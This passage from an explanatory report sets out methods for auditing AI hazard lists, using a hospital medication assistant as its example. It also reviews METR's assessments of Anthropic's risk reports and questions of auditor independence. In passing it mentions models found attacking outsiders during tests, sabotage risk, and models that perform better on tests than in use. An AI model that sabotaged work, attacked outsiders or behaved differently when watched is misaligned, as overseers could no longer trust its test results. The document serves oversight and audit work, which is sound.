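The hospital has at least five control actions: the committee sets a limit, the assistant drafts an order, the dose check holds an order, and the nurse approves or rejects it. Combining these five with RIL-1101's ten ways a control action can go wrong gives a grid of 50 cells. Each cell should contain either an unsafe control action or a reason why there is none. If the cell for a rejection at the wrong time is empty, the auditor knows the list omits the case where the cabinet releases a drug before the cancellation arrives.

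This check takes the least effort because an auditor needs only documents. But a cell can be filled in and still be incomplete. In the cell for drafts that occur when they should not, the hospital's analysts listed too much morphine for a small child. The Garcia error belongs in the same cell, but an auditor who only counted empty cells would not notice that it was missing. A better method is to choose a few cells, write down dangerous situations for each before reading the developer's, and then compare the two lists.

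A language model can fill all 50 cells with plausible text in a minute. To guard against this, the auditor can ask the analysts to explain some cells in person and to name the test each one led to.

### Asking what the developer left out

Some exclusions are reasonable. The hospital might leave opioid theft to its security department, in which case the auditor should ask for that department's list. An entry that reads "suppliers are out of scope" without naming who is responsible for them is worse, because then nobody is checking for the double-strength syrup.

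Written claims about scope give an auditor something to dispute. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* states that its "threat modeling is sufficient" and includes a section on considerations outside its scope. An earlier report, from February, argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, points out that this argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, which could contribute to the same threat.

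Hazards that someone raised but nobody wrote down are harder to find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. An auditor of such an organization has no record of exclusions to examine. Earlier versions of the list, records of merged entries and private interviews can help. In the interviews, the auditor can ask which hazards the person raised that are not on the list now. An engineer who fears being called a troublemaker may not answer honestly, so RIL-1101's questions about dissent matter here.

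A developer can nominally satisfy this check by writing "very unlikely" beside every exclusion. If the audit leads to criticism of each recorded exclusion, staff may record fewer of them, so auditors should be more suspicious of a list with no exclusions than of one with 30 debatable ones.

### Following a hazard to its test results

RIL-1101 says developers should log every hazard and track it until they close it. An auditor can trace each hazard the same way, as NASA's assurance staff do with a flow-down matrix, but should continue to the raw results. For the pounds-for-kilograms scenario, the auditor would open the records of the 600 trials and check whether the drug's dose depended on weight, whether the assistant was running the same version of the model as it is now, and whether the number of failures matches the summary.

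Small errors in a summary can matter. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. If the hospital ran 300 trials of one scenario and recorded one missing result as a pass when that trial had failed, the scenario would wrongly appear to meet a 1% criterion.

The auditor should trace all 20 of the hospital's scenarios. If three of them had faulty records, a random sample of five would miss all three 40% of the time. A list of 3,000 scenarios would require sampling, preferably weighted toward those that could kill someone.

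For tracing, an auditor needs the original records and, ideally, the means to repeat some trials. Otherwise, a developer could present a matrix in which every test passes because none of them creates the dangerous situation. An auditor who reruns ten trials with different patients and drugs has a good chance of finding this.

### Replaying known incidents

An auditor can also collect reports of medication errors and near misses and look for each one on the hazard list. A broad entry such as "a patient receives the wrong treatment" would match almost any report. A match should count only if the list includes the cause of the error and the mitigation works when testers recreate the incident.

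The most informative reports are those the developer has not seen. If an auditor picks 30 of these at random and all 30 match a hazard on the list, the formula for clean trials gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the share of such incidents not covered by the list. This result applies only to the kinds of errors that people report. Most of the reports predate the assistant, so they may include few of the mistakes peculiar to a language model.

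Incidents at other organizations can also help identify gaps in a hazard list. After Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found models attacking outsiders during tests, METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations for similar behavior and, as of August 31, 2026, had found no evidence of it. Any developer that runs such tests could do the same and check whether its hazard list has an entry for a test that reaches a real organization.

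A developer can satisfy this check on paper by adding one narrow entry for each published incident. The auditor can respond by changing the details. For example, if the list now contains two patients called Garcia, the auditor might check whether it also covers two patients who have swapped beds. The auditor needs access to near misses and complaints as well as confirmed accidents, because developers can close awkward reports as "user error".

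### Open-ended red teaming

Red teaming can reveal hazards that appear in no document and have not yet harmed anyone. At the hospital, a pharmacist, a nurse and a security researcher could use an isolated copy of the assistant to try to harm simulated patients in any way they like. They should start without seeing the hazard list, so it doesn't steer them. When they run out of ideas, they can read the list and spend the remaining time on what it leaves out. Someone who doesn't work for the developer should then decide which findings are new.

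The simulation limits what they can find. They could find the Garcia error if two simulated patients share a name, but not the double-strength syrup if the simulated pharmacy never changes its stock.

If a team searching for hazards finds a serious one that is not on the list, that proves the list was incomplete. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the list is complete, since the team may have been inexperienced or had too little time. The report should therefore state how many hours the team worked, what skills its members had and what they had access to. The auditor should also fix the number of hours in advance, so that neither side can end the search when it suits them.

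This check needs the most access, including the assistant's tools and permissions and the ability to turn off individual safeguards. A developer could also easily weaken it by limiting the exercise to one day, restricting it to hazards already on the list, or classifying every new finding as a variant of an old entry.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviews of frontier AI in 2025 and 2026 mostly examined a company's arguments about a few very large risks, so they resemble the checks on exclusions and test results more than a complete audit of a hazard list. METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's reports. The earliest two cited here, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concern the risk that a model will sabotage the work people give it.

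| Review published | Subject | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other materials |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, and other materials |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | The report, and additional non-public materials |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | The internal report only |
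| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | The private report, and extensive non-public data |

In the May review, METR judged the conclusion separately from the evidence for it. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Auditors of hazard lists should also judge the conclusion and the evidence separately. The hospital's assistant might be safe even though its tests don't show it, but the hazard-driven criterion is met only if the tests show that it is safe.

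In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15. But METR thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had described the speed-up of its research as "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

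The public statement was consistent with the central estimate of 1.97, but with almost any allowance for error, that estimate does not show that the true value is below the threshold of 2. The hazard-driven criterion therefore compares the threshold with an upper confidence limit instead of a central estimate. Only a reviewer with access to the private report could have noticed how close the estimate was to the threshold.

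METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies did not remove any information that was important to its conclusions.

### Who controls the auditor's access

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

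Anthropic has tried to answer part of this objection. In October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, so they cannot own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

The right to publish has also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, but when a company has a veto, readers can't tell how many reviews it has stopped. The terms of the November review let Anthropic redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended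 on the missing information.

METR's published criticisms are evidence against the strongest version of Gyges's argument, although outsiders can't know what METR chose to leave out. But Gyges is right about authority, because the NRC can refuse a license to an applicant whose hazard analysis is poor, while METR can only publish its opinion. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code commit, with some exemptions, to admitting external evaluators, but they still choose the evaluators. The hospital could go further by having its insurer choose and pay the auditor, under a contract that guarantees access until the report is published.

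### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Most of the hospital's list is safe to publish, because an attacker gains very little from knowing that clerks confuse pounds with kilograms. A public list of ways to make the assistant order opioids, though, would help a thief. The hospital could publish its hazards, the number of scenarios under each, the accepted failure rates, the measured limits, and the number of entries removed since the last version. The auditor could read the attack prompts and exact test inputs in confidence.

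An auditor who reviews confidential hazard lists needs secure systems. METR reported that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to run public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An auditor that keeps the hazard lists of several developers is a more attractive target than any one developer. Reading the lists only on the developers' own computers reduces that danger but makes it easier for a developer to cut off access.

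Confidentiality can also prevent readers from checking an auditor's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

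Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on such opaque judgments. She values outside evaluators but worries that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone could verify or falsify. She also notes that a model may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught it to.

A hazard list with an accepted failure rate for each scenario would give an outside auditor specific claims to test, such as "The dose check misses fewer than 1% of overdoses caused by a wrong weight." It would not solve the problem of models that behave better in tests than in use. For that, other researchers need to see how the developer ran the tests, so developers should publish their methods even if they withhold the inputs.

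### When the auditor should return

An audit can be out of date before it is published. METR's November review appeared nearly four months after July 15, the date of the models it covered. The hospital's vendor might release a new model in that time.

RIL-1101 treats any change to a safety system as the start of a new review cycle. This is reasonable for a reactor, whose safety software seldom changes, but a hospital that edits its assistant's instructions every week could never finish an audit. RIL-1101 makes the rule more practical by also having the developer analyze what each change affects and someone independent verify that analysis. Correcting a typo in the instructions might require repeating only a few trials, while giving the assistant access to scanned letters would require searching for hazards again.

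The hospital and its auditor should agree in advance on what triggers a new analysis. Obvious triggers are a new model, tool or group of users, a new route to the dispensing cabinet, a serious incident at another hospital, and the failure of an assumption recorded in the analysis. Software can enforce some of these. For example, the hazard list could record the model version the auditor examined, and the assistant could stop drafting orders if its model version differs. The hospital would then need another way to write orders until the review is complete. An abrupt shutdown could delay urgent drugs, so it also belongs on the hazard list, under H-2.
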